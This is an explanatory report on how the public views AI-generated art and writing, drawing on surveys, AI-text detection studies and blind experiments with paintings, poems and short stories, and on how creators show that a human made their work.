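# Public attitudes toward AI-generated art and writing, and how creators show that a human made their work

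## AI-made art and writing, and how audiences came to ask who made a work

AI-made art and writing are pictures and texts that a generative model produces from a person's instructions. The model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of human work, and the instructions, or prompt, can run from a few words to several pages. Such programs reached the general public in 2022. By November 2026, people were creating 4 billion images a week with one company's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Before 2022, a finished illustration was decent evidence that somebody had learned to draw, and a readable short story was evidence that somebody had written it, but neither inference is safe now. Audiences have begun to ask who made a work, and some artists and writers have begun to prepare an answer.

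### From instructions to pictures and text

Many image generators work by diffusion. During training, developers add random noise to millions of captioned pictures and adjust the model until it can remove the noise in small steps. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeats this removal, with the prompt guiding each step, until shapes and colours that fit the description appear. The result does not copy any one training image, as BMCC OpenLab's *AI Generative Image Overview*, a teaching page from a New York community college, explains, but the model could not exist without those images. Newer products have added features to this process. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode that can search the web and develop a bare prompt before the final image appears. Users can also ask for changes over several rounds while the characters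 stay the same.

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the conversation so far. The program draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same prompt can yield a different story each time. The probabilities come from training on human writing, and developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared stories from models at successive stages of training and found that this later training makes the writing more predictable. As Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, models also pick up and exaggerate the habits of prose that is overrepresented in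 their training material, most famously the em dash.

As of late 2026, the best image models produce broken anatomy and gibberish lettering less often than they used to, according to a test described in *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026). Thirteen production professionals compared leading models for Everypixel, which sells its own image tools. One of the best models, GPT Image 2, ranked above photographs overall, though it had no clear advantage when the professionals compared the two directly. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that most ready-made image detectors did about as well as a coin toss at telling real pictures from those made by 26 recent generators.

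News coverage in 2026 reported similar results for short fiction. dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) covered research from Cambridge University Press in August, and Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reported something similar in December. CNN Indonesia's *Studi* (2026) described an experiment in which readers found AI short stories more engaging than human ones. These results concern ordinary readers and do not show that chatbots write as well as the best writers. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites earlier research in which stories by expert writers still came out as more creative than AI ones.

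AI prose can carry traces of its origin that readers miss. AI detectors are programs that estimate from a finished work whether AI produced it, and the best ones for text are now very accurate under test conditions. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose chatbots can also detect AI text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI texts, level with the specialist detector Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents. These figures come from documents of known origin, mostly either fully human or fully AI, whereas much of what people now write and draw is a mix of the two.

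### Where "made by AI" begins

A work is AI-generated when a model mainly produced its words or image from a person's instructions. It is AI-assisted when a person made the work and used AI for part of it, such as ideas, editing or backgrounds. Amazon uses the same terms in the rules of Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), its self-publishing service. These rules are useful for testing hard cases because authors have to apply them.

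An old-fashioned spell-checker compares words with a dictionary, and nobody thinks of the result as AI writing. But a novelist who asks a chatbot to fix the typos in a chapter may get back smoother sentences as well. Under Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines*, that chapter is AI-assisted, and the author need not mention it. The test collections that Desai and colleagues used label any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one collection change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only when the editing passes a certain threshold. Because the definitions differed so much, the researchers declined to score Pangram on these documents. Even light editing can affect vocabulary. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found the word "notably" about 27 times as often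 in AI-edited text as in human text.

If a writer asks a chatbot for ten plots, picks one and writes every sentence alone, Amazon KDP again treats the book as AI-assisted and doesn't ask for a statement. Desai and colleagues distinguish a text's ideas (the claims, events and order its author chose) from its prose, and this story falls under AI ideas and human prose. A reader who loves a mystery for its twist might feel cheated, but one who cares about the sentences would have no complaint. The borrowed plot can also be hard to spot. On a small set of such stories, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 judged the origin of the ideas correctly 98% of the time, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30% of the time.

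Whether an image counts as AI-generated can depend on the order in which the work was done. If an illustrator generates a picture and then spends two days repainting the face, the hands and the light until little of the original surface shows, Amazon KDP still classifies it as AI-generated, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". If another illustrator draws a figure by hand and has a model fill in the landscape behind it, the picture would ordinarily be called AI-assisted, although the model may have produced more of the visible surface than in the first one. Amazon's rule depends on whether a person or a model made the initial version. A rule based on how much of the final image the model produced could easily reverse the two labels.

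An unedited chatbot story is AI-generated in the sense that the model wrote the words, but the user's contribution can still vary enormously. One user might type a single line about a lighthouse, while another supplies the characters and a chapter outline and sends the draft back forty times. Walsh (2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from an older dataset in *AI Fiction in the Wild* and found that over a third involved generating fiction. Some of the heaviest users requested and revised versions of much the same story over long periods. Such a user makes many choices about the story without writing a sentence of it, and may sincerely feel like its author.

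"Made by AI" could refer to the ideas, the execution, the first version or the amount of machine work in the final version, and the same piece can be AI-made in one of these senses but not another. The amount is also hard to measure on a single scale. *MixDetect* (2026) calculates the quantity of AI editing in a text by multiplying the share of the text that was edited by the strength of the edits. Lightly polishing half of an essay, at a strength of 0.2, gives a score of 0.1. Completely rewriting one tenth of it gives the same score, even though the essay then contains a passage that its author did not write.

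Detectors do not settle who wrote a text, because someone has to choose the score at which it stops counting as human. Open Pangram, a freely available detector, gives each text a score from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, counted a web page as showing meaningful signs of AI from 0.2 upward. For the same family of detector, *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* set the boundary between human and AI-edited text at 0.16, and between AI-edited and AI-generated text at 0.63. A page that scores 0.18 is therefore AI-edited by the second standard but shows no meaningful signs of AI by Pew's. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) grouped articles that a detector had labelled "Possibly AI" and "Likely AI" as "mixed", which implies that a human and an AI both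 wrote them, when the original labels expressed only uncertainty about who did. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, warn that neither a detector's score nor its thresholds are equivalent to authorship.

The same vagueness affects disclosure, a creator's or publisher's statement of whether and how they used AI. Depending on the definition, an honest author can answer either "yes" or "no" when asked whether they used it. It also matters who receives the disclosure. Amazon KDP requires authors to tell Amazon about AI-generated content, but its guidelines contain nothing about telling buyers.

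### How the question spread, and how much AI text there is

Questions about who made a work began with pictures. During 2022 DALL-E 2, Midjourney and, in August, Stable Diffusion let people without training produce images that observers began to compare with photographs and human drawings. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the questions spread to prose. Publishing platforms had to respond within a year, and *New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content* (Cader, 2023) dates Amazon's rule to September 2023. By summer 2025 the questions had reached journalism, where an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles, cited by Visokay and colleagues, found AI use in roughly 9%. In 2026 around half of American adults said they used chatbots, including 24% of all adults who said they did so daily, and literary prizes were facing accusations of AI use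 in their winning stories.

The best-known measure of how much web text involves AI comes from a study that Bestvater and colleagues published for Pew in August 2026. They drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from the July 2026 snapshot of Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web, and used Open Pangram to check the text for AI authorship. Ten percent of the pages showed significant signs of it, a category that includes substantial editing by AI. Many pages in the sample were too old for a chatbot to have written them, but among pages that appeared after ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third.

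The second figure covers only pages that carry a publication date in their code. Only 10% to 15% of pages do, the Pew Research Center notes, and they are not a random subset of the web, so the share among all new pages could be higher or lower. AI text is also unevenly spread. In the 2026 samples, Bestvater and colleagues found it on around one in ten .com pages and about 1% of pages from American universities and government bodies (.edu and .gov).

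Visokay and colleagues arrive at much higher numbers from the same archive, estimating that about 24% of pages in all languages and about 33% of English-only pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Like Pew, they used Open Pangram as their main detector, but they corrected for its mistakes and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. The correction for missed AI text probably explains only a small part of the difference. In tests on unfamiliar material, the detector caught about 73% of fully AI-generated English text, so correcting for that would raise Pew's 10% to about 14%.

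The choice of cut-off looks like a bigger factor. On pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which people must have written, Pew's cut-off flagged about 1%, while the one Visokay and colleagues chose flagged 4.5% of English-only pages. They seem to have tuned the detector to pick up fainter traces of AI and then subtracted the expected false alarms. If so, the two studies disagree partly about how much AI editing makes a page count as AI-generated, the same question that spell-checking raises.

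Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran a detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels on sale at Amazon, with release dates from January 2023 to March 2026. The detector flagged more than a quarter of the text as AI in 20% of the novels, a smaller amount in 17%, and none in 63%. None of the novels disclosed whether they contained AI text, so buyers could not use disclosures to tell which ones did.

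### Three different questions

Arguments about AI art and writing often confuse questions that need different evidence. Surveys record what people say they think of such work, while experiments test how they judge actual pictures or stories, and the results may not agree. In research covered by CNN Indonesia, participants found the AI stories more engaging but placed a higher value on work they believed a person had written.

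Showing that a human did the work is a practical problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on the other two. The finished work is often poor evidence of who made it. A novel with a borrowed plot can pass every test of its prose, and a hand-painted picture may look exactly like a generated one. Creators who want to be believed have therefore turned to evidence outside the work, such as recordings, drafts and certificates, and some writers have changed their style to avoid sounding like a chatbot.

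## What people say about AI art and writing in surveys

In surveys, people lean against AI-generated art and writing, but how far they lean depends a lot on which imagined case the question describes. About half of Americans say they would think less of a painting they liked if they learned that AI had made it, and around two in three say they want humans to make art. In Britain, nearly three in four say they would be less likely to read an article that AI had partly written.

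### Finding out afterwards

The most useful single survey is the Pew Research Center's, conducted from 9 to 15 June 2025 among 5,023 American adults. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, so nearly every adult has some chance of taking part. Kennedy (2025), in *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, describes seven scenarios in which a person learns about AI's role only afterward. The painting question began "Imagine you see a painting you really like". Respondents then learned that AI had made it and said whether this would make them like it more or less, or would not change their view.

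| What AI turned out to have done | View would get worse | View would not change |
|---|---|---|
| Helped write a political candidate's speech | 71% | 25% |
| Would decide on the respondent's loan application | 57% | 35% |
| Wrote an informative news article | 56% | 36% |
| Made a painting | 49% | 48% |
| Recommended a promising medical treatment | 45% | 41% |
| Handled a customer service conversation | 41% | 53% |
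| Created a song | 38% | 58% |

For the painting, almost exactly half the public would mind, and hardly anyone would like it more. For the song, a clear majority would not care.

The speech and painting questions differ in more than the medium, so the top row doesn't prove that people mind AI writing more than AI pictures. The speech question asked how respondents would feel about a candidate who had help from AI, while the painting question asked about a painting made entirely by AI. The smaller use of AI therefore drew the stronger reaction. A candidate presents a speech as a statement of personal conviction, so AI help can look like deception, whereas nobody in the painting scenario claimed to have painted the picture.

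The reaction to the painting is also in the middle of the list, close to the reaction to a medical recommendation. Some of the dislike is therefore probably general unease about AI that has little to do with art. In the same survey, 50% of adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 10% said the reverse (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*).

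Answers varied by race and ethnicity. Kennedy reports that 54% of White adults would like the painting less, compared with 49% of Asian, 40% of Hispanic and 34% of Black adults. For the news article, the shares were 62% of White, 51% of Asian, 44% of Hispanic and 42% of Black adults. Age alone would produce the opposite pattern, because Black and Hispanic Americans are younger on average than White Americans, and younger people object more to AI paintings.

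### One liked painting and AI art in general

Pew's question is about a painting that the respondent already likes, which makes a favorable answer more likely. Answers are more hostile to AI when the question is about who should make art in general. Ipsos' *People still largely prefer humans to create content, not AI*, which appears to date from 2025, found that about three in four Americans wanted humans to create news and entertainment, and two in three wanted humans to create art and marketing. Ipsos had asked the question for a couple of years, and the answers had changed little. The same person can easily think that humans should make art and still like a particular AI painting.

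Pew's question does not measure how much less people would like the painting, so someone who would like it slightly less gives the same answer as someone who would take it off the wall. Ipsos's question did not mention price or quality, so respondents could state a preference for humans without giving anything up.

People object most to AI in film-making when it would take over a role that audiences associate with a particular performer or writer. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 1,082 American adults polled from 1 to 5 April 2026 judged ten film-making uses of AI drawn at random from a list of fifteen. Replacing all the actors with AI characters was unacceptable to 71%. Half objected to an AI script and 47% to an AI musical score, while 22% objected to AI visual effects and the same share to AI subtitles.

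Two items in that list differ mainly in who wrote the script. An entirely AI-generated film, with no human actors or writers, was unacceptable to 57% of respondents. The figure was 13 points lower, at 44%, when AI generated all the visuals and sound from a human-written script. Many people apparently care about where the ideas came from as well as who executed them.

People's answers also depend on whose work AI is compared with. An older poll of over 2,000 American adults, covered in TheWrap's *Most US Adults Think AI Does Better Work Than They Do*, found that more than 60% thought AI improved on their own art, and only 11% thought it made their art worse. Most people can't draw well, so these respondents could still have a low opinion of AI art. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026) asked 1,110 adults in July how AI compares with people in general at answering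 questions that require creativity. A quarter said AI was better and 37% said it was worse. On factual questions, the same respondents favoured AI by 44% to 18%.

### Wanting to know, and doubting that one can tell

Americans agree much more about disclosing AI use than about AI-generated paintings. Kennedy and colleagues found that 76% thought it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text came from AI or from people, but 53% were not too or not at all confident that they could tell.

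That confidence seems to be falling. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier American poll, 33% thought they could always or usually tell text by a person from text by AI. When YouGov repeated the question in April 2026, the figure was 25%. The share who thought they could tell photographs from AI images fell from 38% to 31%, and the share for music fell from 28% to 22%. These figures are people's own estimates of their ability, not test results. Ordinary readers do poorly at recognising AI stories, so the estimates have moved in the right direction.

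YouGov surveyed 2,014 adults in Britain on 19 and 20 February 2026 for *What do the public think of AI-written articles*. It found that 72% would be less likely to read an article if AI had written part of it, and 3% would be more likely. The 72% is higher than the 56% of Americans who said they would think less of a news article they had found informative if they learned AI was involved. The surveys differ in timing as well as country, since the British respondents were asked about deciding whether to read an article and the Americans about one they had already read.

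The same poll asked when journalists should disclose their use of AI. For both news articles and opinion pieces, 91% wanted disclosure if AI wrote them without a human editor. With a human editor, support was still 80% for news and 82% for opinion. It was 79% for AI visuals and graphics, 71% for article summaries and 60% for cases where AI had only suggested ideas. For proofreading, 49% wanted disclosure, more than opposed it.

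These expectations are far stricter than Amazon's rules for self-published authors, which don't require them to disclose AI-assisted work. If British readers feel the same way about novels as they do about newspapers, most would want to know if a chatbot came up with the plot. But they may feel differently about novels, because people rely on news to be accurate and don't expect that of a thriller.

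People also seem to hold others to a higher standard than themselves. Cawley (2026), in *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI*, reports on a poll in which half of adults said they would publish such work without disclosing it, even though they believed others should. One news report of a poll is weaker evidence than a Pew survey, but the result fits the lack of disclosure that Chakrabarty and colleagues found in self-published novels. Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to give the public the openness about AI use that it says it wants.

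### Younger people use AI more and object to it more

Adults under 30 are the age group most hostile to AI art in Pew's data, even though they grew up with digital tools and use chatbots the most. Kennedy reports that 66% of them would like a painting less after learning that AI made it, compared with 36% of adults aged 65 and older. For a song, the figures are 53% and 26%.

Adults under 30 also use AI more than older adults do. YouGov's *Writing and AI* (2025) surveyed 1,147 American adults from 27 to 29 August 2025 and found that 43% of those under 30 never used AI to help them write, compared with 76% of those 65 and older. In a February 2026 survey charted in Pew Research Center's *Unlike older Americans, adults under 30 are just as likely to think* (2026), 34% of adults under 30 did not use chatbots at all, compared with 77% of the oldest group.

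Young adults who use chatbots and those who object to AI paintings may be partly different people, but the two groups must overlap. If about 66% of under-30s use chatbots and 66% would like a painting less if AI made it, the two shares add up to 132%, so at least 32% must belong to both groups. That figure is rough because the surveys were eight months apart.

Using AI may put some young adults off it. In the February 2026 survey, 25% of under-30s said chatbots help their own creativity and 20% said they hurt it, compared with 10% and 2% of adults aged 65 and older. Among chatbot users, roughly 31% of under-30s think the tools hurt their creativity, compared with about 9% of those 65 and older. Young adults are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on other people. Kennedy and colleagues found that 61% of them expect AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 53% of all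 adults.

However, people who use AI heavily don't generally think less of it. In July 2026, YouGov found that they were more likely than people who rarely or never use AI to say it is better than humans at questions requiring creativity. So familiarity alone can't explain why young people object. Something else about their age must matter, such as worry about future jobs or the opinions of friends, but the polls don't establish what it is. A student can also find a chatbot useful for writing an email and want nothing to do with AI in music.

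### More use, without more approval

More Americans are using AI to write. In August 2025, 60% of American adults told YouGov that they never used AI tools to help them write. The figure fell to 54% in April 2026 and to 51% about a year after the first poll, according to YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, while the share using AI to write at least weekly rose from 12% to 17%. The first two polls each have a margin of error of about four points, so the early drop could partly be noise, but the nine-point fall over the year is unlikely to be due to chance. Similarly, American Academy of Arts & Sciences (2026) found in a January 2026 survey that 40% of adults had used AI to write a paragraph or more, and 44% to revise a text.

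Most people who write with AI use it to assist their own writing. In April 2026, YouGov found that about half of people who used AI to write had used it for ideas, about half for research, and 45% to reword particular sentences. Only 14% had sent a whole AI-written document or message without editing it, up from 8% the previous August. That 14% is roughly 6% of all adults.

Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of American adults using AI to create images also rose, from 16% in April 2025 to 24% in March 2026.

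YouGov's polls do not show people becoming more open to using AI for images or emails. Between *AI Uses*, its spring 2025 poll, and its April 2026 poll, the share who had ever created or edited an image with AI barely changed, from 29% to 31%. The share who had not done so and would not consider it went from 33% to 37%. For writing an email, such refusals rose from 44% to 52%, while the share who had used AI stayed at 20%. The increase in refusals for images is small enough to be chance, but the increase for emails is probably real. Some people who were once open to trying AI seem to have decided against it, although each poll surveyed different people, so the results cannot show whether any individual changed their mind.

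These numbers also show how much a question's wording can matter. On one YouGov measure, fewer people were avoiding AI in their writing, yet on another, the share who had ever used AI to "draft or proofread written content" fell from 28% to 24% in roughly the same period. The share of people who have ever done something is unlikely to fall that much in a year, so the drop more likely comes from differences in sampling or in what people count as drafting. It is safer to infer a trend from one repeated question than to compare two questions that only sound alike.

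Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' general opinion of AI worsened in 2026, especially among young adults, after improving for two years. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) also found deep scepticism, including among younger adults, alongside record use of chatbots. So far, these figures give little support to the idea that people will accept AI work once they get used to the tools.

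### What working writers say

Professional writers use AI more than the public does and worry about it a lot. *AI and the Writing Profession* (2025), commissioned by the American ghostwriting agency Gotham Ghostwriters with the author Josh Bernoff, was a survey of 1,190 writing professionals and 291 fiction authors. Overall, 61% used AI tools, and one in four of the professionals and one in five of the fiction authors used them daily. In the same year, 5% of American adults told YouGov they used AI daily to help them write, though that question was narrower.

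AI use varies widely between kinds of writer. In Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (2025), 84% of people who write "thought leadership", meaning articles that promote the expertise of an executive or company, used AI, as did 73% of those in public relations and communications. Journalists and fiction authors were the least likely to use it, and fiction authors were much warier of it than the other writers. Four in five respondents were not fiction authors, so the overall figure reflects commercial writing more than novels.

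Although 61% of writers use AI, they mostly keep it out of the finished text. In the Gotham Ghostwriters survey, the most common task was suggesting titles, which 72% of AI users had used it for. Publishers Weekly reports that only 7% of respondents had published AI-generated text, even though the AI users thought the technology raised their productivity by 31% on average.

Writers' worries also differ from the public's. About eight in ten feared that AI was contributing to boring writing, nine in ten were concerned about AI making up facts, and 81% were concerned about companies training models on copyrighted work without permission. Writers who used AI shared these concerns with those who didn't, so using a tool doesn't imply approval of how it was built. *AI Survey Reveals Deep Divide Among Writers* (Holloway, 2026), on the survey's second edition, focuses instead on how differently users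 and non-users see the technology. Both findings can be true, since two writers can be equally angry about copyright and still disagree about whether to use AI.

The survey's respondents were not a random sample, because there is no complete register of writers to draw one from, so its percentages may not hold for the profession as a whole. The differences between groups of respondents are probably more reliable than the overall totals.

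### Evidence from other countries

Most of the detailed polling on AI art comes from the United States, and some British polling covers writing. Elsewhere, the larger surveys are about news. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covered attitudes to AI in journalism in several countries and found that weekly use of generative AI had risen from 18% to 34%. Its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covered nine countries, including Argentina, Japan, France and three in the Nordic region. In Denmark, the Center for Contemporary Cultures of Text's *How Professionals and Students Use AI for Text and Communication* (2026) compared writing professionals with high school students in late 2025.

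This work helps show that use is also growing outside the United States, but it is weak evidence of what people in Argentina or Japan think of AI paintings. The American figures for paintings differ by 20 points between White and Black adults, so the average in another country could easily differ from the American one.

### From stated opinions to behaviour

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), Martin Abel, an economist, and Reed Johnson, a lecturer in Russian, tested whether people act on what they say about AI writing. They asked 654 participants to judge a short story labeled as written by either a human or AI. An AI tool had in fact written it, in the style of the American author Jason Brown. Participants then said how much money they would give up, and how much work they would do, to read the rest. Their choices had real consequences, unlike answers in a poll.

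Many consumers "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are", according to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025). In the study, people who saw a story labeled as AI-generated rated it lower, as Pew's results would suggest. But they spent as long reading it, and were as willing to pay and work for the ending, as people who thought a human had written it. This was true even among the 36% who said they valued human writing more than AI writing.

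The 36% in the experiment were only about 235 people, too few to rule out a modest difference in what they would pay. More importantly, everyone had already read the beginning of the story, and curiosity about how it ends can outweigh a principle. The 72% of British adults who would be less likely to read an AI article were talking about whether to start one. A label on a book cover might therefore reduce sales even if a label halfway through would not.

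Stated attitudes predict fairly well how people will rate a work once they know that AI made it, and which audiences will complain the most. They predict spending much less well, and they can't predict what people will enjoy when they aren't told who made it. A dislike of AI work affects a reader's judgement only when the reader believes that AI was involved. Only a quarter of Americans are confident that they can usually recognise AI text, and few authors volunteer that they used AI, so many people who object to such work are probably reading it without realising.

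## What people choose when they are not told who made a work

When nobody says who made a picture or a story, researchers can ask people to guess whether it was a human or an AI, or ask how much they like it. These questions measure different things. People who score 50% on the guessing task, no better than chance, can still strongly prefer either human or AI work, because they can respond to real differences between the two without knowing which kind of author produces which. Similarly, many people who can't name a grape variety still reliably prefer one wine to another. Someone who spots AI work every time may also enjoy it.

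### The AI Art Turing Test

In autumn 2024, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, posted 50 pictures and asked readers which ones a person had made. The set included 24 admired works by people, some painted on panels in the 1400s and others drawn digitally in recent years. The other 26 came from people who make AI art. Alexander excluded AI images with obvious flaws, such as garbled lettering or malformed hands. The median score among 11,123 respondents was 60%, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

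Chen, Zhu and Zheng reanalysed the full set of answers in *Beauty Is Human* (2026). Respondents believed a person had made 63% of the human pictures and 42% of the AI ones. Expertise helped a little. The 379 respondents who called art their job or greatest passion scored 67% on average, compared with 59% for those who knew almost nothing about it.

After judging the pictures, respondents named a favourite, and 55.6% chose an AI picture. This is close to the 52% expected from random choice, given the share of AI pictures in the set. The most popular choice, *Riverside Cafe*, was an AI picture, and so were six of the top ten. Carefully chosen AI pictures were about as popular on a screen as admired human work, but this doesn't show that people prefer AI art.

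Dislike of AI art only modestly affected which pictures people chose. Respondents rated AI art "on an artistic level" from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive).

| Opinion of AI art | Chose an AI favourite | Share of those who thought a person made it | Chose an AI favourite and thought a person made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most negative) | 47% | 80% | 37% |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 41% |
| 3 | 55% | 69% | 38% |
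| 4 | 60% | 64% | 39% |
| 5 (most positive) | 60% | 56% | 34% |

The most hostile group chose AI pictures only about five percentage points less often than if they had chosen at random. They were the most accurate of the five groups at telling AI pictures from human ones, scoring 64% across the whole test. Yet when their favourite was an AI picture, four in five believed a person had made it.

Chen and colleagues found two reasons for that belief. First, the hostile respondents tended to choose AI pictures that looked more human-made to others. Of the other respondents, 54% thought a person had made those pictures, compared with 38% for the AI pictures that admirers of AI art chose. Second, when both groups chose the same picture, the hostile respondents were still about nine percentage points more likely to think a person had made it.

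Respondents can have a low opinion of AI art in general and still like some examples of it without being hypocrites, just as somebody who dislikes opera may love one aria. They also gave their opinions after looking at the pictures, so the test itself may have influenced their answers.

### Why favourites look human

Respondents thought their own favourite picture was human work 76.6% of the time. People who had chosen something else thought the same pictures were human work 54.6% of the time.

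That comparison could mislead if some people say "human" about almost everything, or if some pictures look human-made to almost everyone, so Chen and colleagues corrected for both. Suppose the average picture gets the answer "human" half the time. If one respondent gives that answer 5 percentage points more often than average, and one picture receives it 10 points more often than average, that respondent should call that picture human about 65% of the time. Respondents said "human" about their favourite pictures an average of 22.1 percentage points more often than this kind of calculation predicted.

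The link between liking a picture and thinking a human made it was positive for all 50 pictures, ranging from 5 to 38 points. It was almost the same for AI favourites as for human ones, so liking a picture did not help respondents work out who made it. They were about 21 points more accurate on human favourites than on other human pictures, and about 21 points less accurate on AI favourites than on other AI pictures.

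People may like a picture more because they think a human painted it. If so, the link between believing a picture is human-made and liking it should be stronger among people who dislike AI art, and it was, at 24.8 points for the most hostile group and 16.6 for the most favourable. The order of the questions also allows for this explanation, because respondents named a favourite only after judging every picture and could have chosen from those they had already decided were human.

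People may instead believe a picture is human-made because they enjoy it. On this account, which gives the paper its title, they reason that a picture that moves them must have come from someone with feelings. That would explain why the link between enjoyment and belief remained sizeable even among admirers of AI art, who have less reason to mark a picture down for being AI. Some respondents nearly said this themselves. When their written explanations mentioned qualities such as beauty, soul or emotion, 80% of the accompanying judgements were "human". But only 1.7% of explanations for pictures mentioned such qualities, while 13.9% mentioned technical clues such as hands or inconsistencies. Perhaps few people reason this way, or few notice when they do.

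A third possibility is that something else causes both reactions. One viewer might sense a deliberate intention in a particular picture, and so both like it and credit it to a person. The correction for person and picture can't remove this effect, because it accounts for how a person answers in general and how a picture looks in general, but not for how one picture strikes one person. Chen and colleagues could test only simpler versions of this explanation. Fans of a style might call everything in that style human, but the link was still 19 to 20 points when the researchers compared each favourite with similar-looking pictures. Recognising famous paintings didn't explain the link either, since it was just as strong among the 4,704 respondents who had seen none of the pictures before.

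People may also want their answers to be consistent. In an older experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, 65 people rated images and guessed their origin in random order, and the link appeared whichever task came first. A wish for consistency would produce that result, but so would any of the other explanations.

To separate these two processes, researchers would need to change either the enjoyment or the belief while keeping the picture the same. Chen and colleagues suggest pointing out an irrelevant source of pleasure, perhaps pleasant music in the room. People who were treating their pleasure as evidence of a human artist should then rely on it less. If belief comes first, the reminder should change little. Both processes probably operate, since experiments with labels show that belief can change ratings, but the existing data don't show how much each contributes to the 22 points.

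### Poems that readers liked and misattributed

Two experiments by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery compared poems by ChatGPT 3.5 with poems by established poets. In the first, which had 1,634 readers according to PYMNTS's *AI Verse Tops Human Poetry in Reader Study, Rattling Creative Markets*, readers said who they thought had written each poem and how sure they were. They judged the AI poems to be human-written more often than they did the poets' work.

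The second experiment also measured how much people liked the poems. Its 696 participants read five poems by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson, T. S. Eliot and the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky, and five that ChatGPT had written in the styles of other poets. They rated each poem on fourteen qualities. The researchers randomly told some participants that a named poet had written each poem and told others that an AI program had. A third group of 230 people were not told who wrote the poems and, after rating each one, guessed whether a person or an AI program had written it.

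The third group guessed correctly 47.3% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Yet they rated the quality of the AI poems at an average of 5.30 on a seven-point scale, and the human poems at 4.18. They responded to a difference between the two sets but attributed it to the wrong authors. In their reanalysis, Chen and colleagues found that each extra point in a poem's rating made a reader 11.5 percentage points more likely to call it human, and that this increase was almost identical for AI and human poems.

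These readers rated each poem before guessing whether a human wrote it, the reverse of the order in the picture test, so they could not have picked a favourite from works they had already declared human. This doesn't prove that liking came first, because a reader can begin to suspect a chatbot in the first line.

Participants who saw a poet's name rated the poems 0.81 points higher than those who were told AI wrote them. Among participants who had to guess, poems they credited to a person scored 0.89 points higher than poems they credited to AI. The similar gaps fit the idea that a guess affects ratings much as a label does, but only the first measures a causal effect, because the researchers assigned the labels at random. That effect combines human authorship with reputation, because the human label named a famous poet.

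Both gaps were smaller than the 1.12-point advantage the AI poems had when readers knew nothing about the author, so in this experiment the poems themselves made somewhat more difference than the label did.

Part of the AI poems' advantage may be that they were easier to read. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, participants compared pairs of texts, one human and one AI, and found the human text more readable only about 30% of the time, but they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Participants who received feedback on their answers partly unlearned this assumption. Readers who aren't told that a poem is by Chaucer or Eliot could make the same mistake and take a difficult line for AI nonsense.

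### Short stories

In August 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published *Bot or not*, a study of short fiction. The dpa and Marketplace reports about readers failing to recognise AI stories both cover this study, so they count as one result. In the first experiment, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. The researchers told each reader that a person had written the story or that ChatGPT had, and some of these attributions were false.

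The experiment was therefore not strictly blind. But about half the readers received each label regardless of who had written the story, so the labels should largely cancel out when comparing the texts. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that AI stories scored 6% higher than human ones for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Ratings of AI stories rose by about another 3% when readers believed a person had written them. The differences are modest, and with only six stories, one weak human story could account for much of them.

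In a second experiment, around 900 people tried to identify the author. They were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in the other. The lower score is below chance, which suggests that readers noticed real differences but drew the wrong conclusion from them, as the poetry readers did. People who were more familiar with AI systems guessed more accurately. Those who said they had a literary background did worse, perhaps because they expected a chatbot to write badly.

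*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) reports that, across several sets of stories, 67% of preferences went to the AI story over its human counterpart. Participants also said which story was more kitsch, a word for art with an easy or sentimental appeal that not everyone uses in the same way. Among those who understood kitsch simply as bad art, 29% enjoyed the AI story more when they had judged it more kitsch, compared with 91% when they had judged the human story more kitsch. The pattern reversed among readers who associated kitsch with fluency, at 80% and 52% respectively. Some readers apparently recognise a smooth, easy quality in AI fiction and like it.

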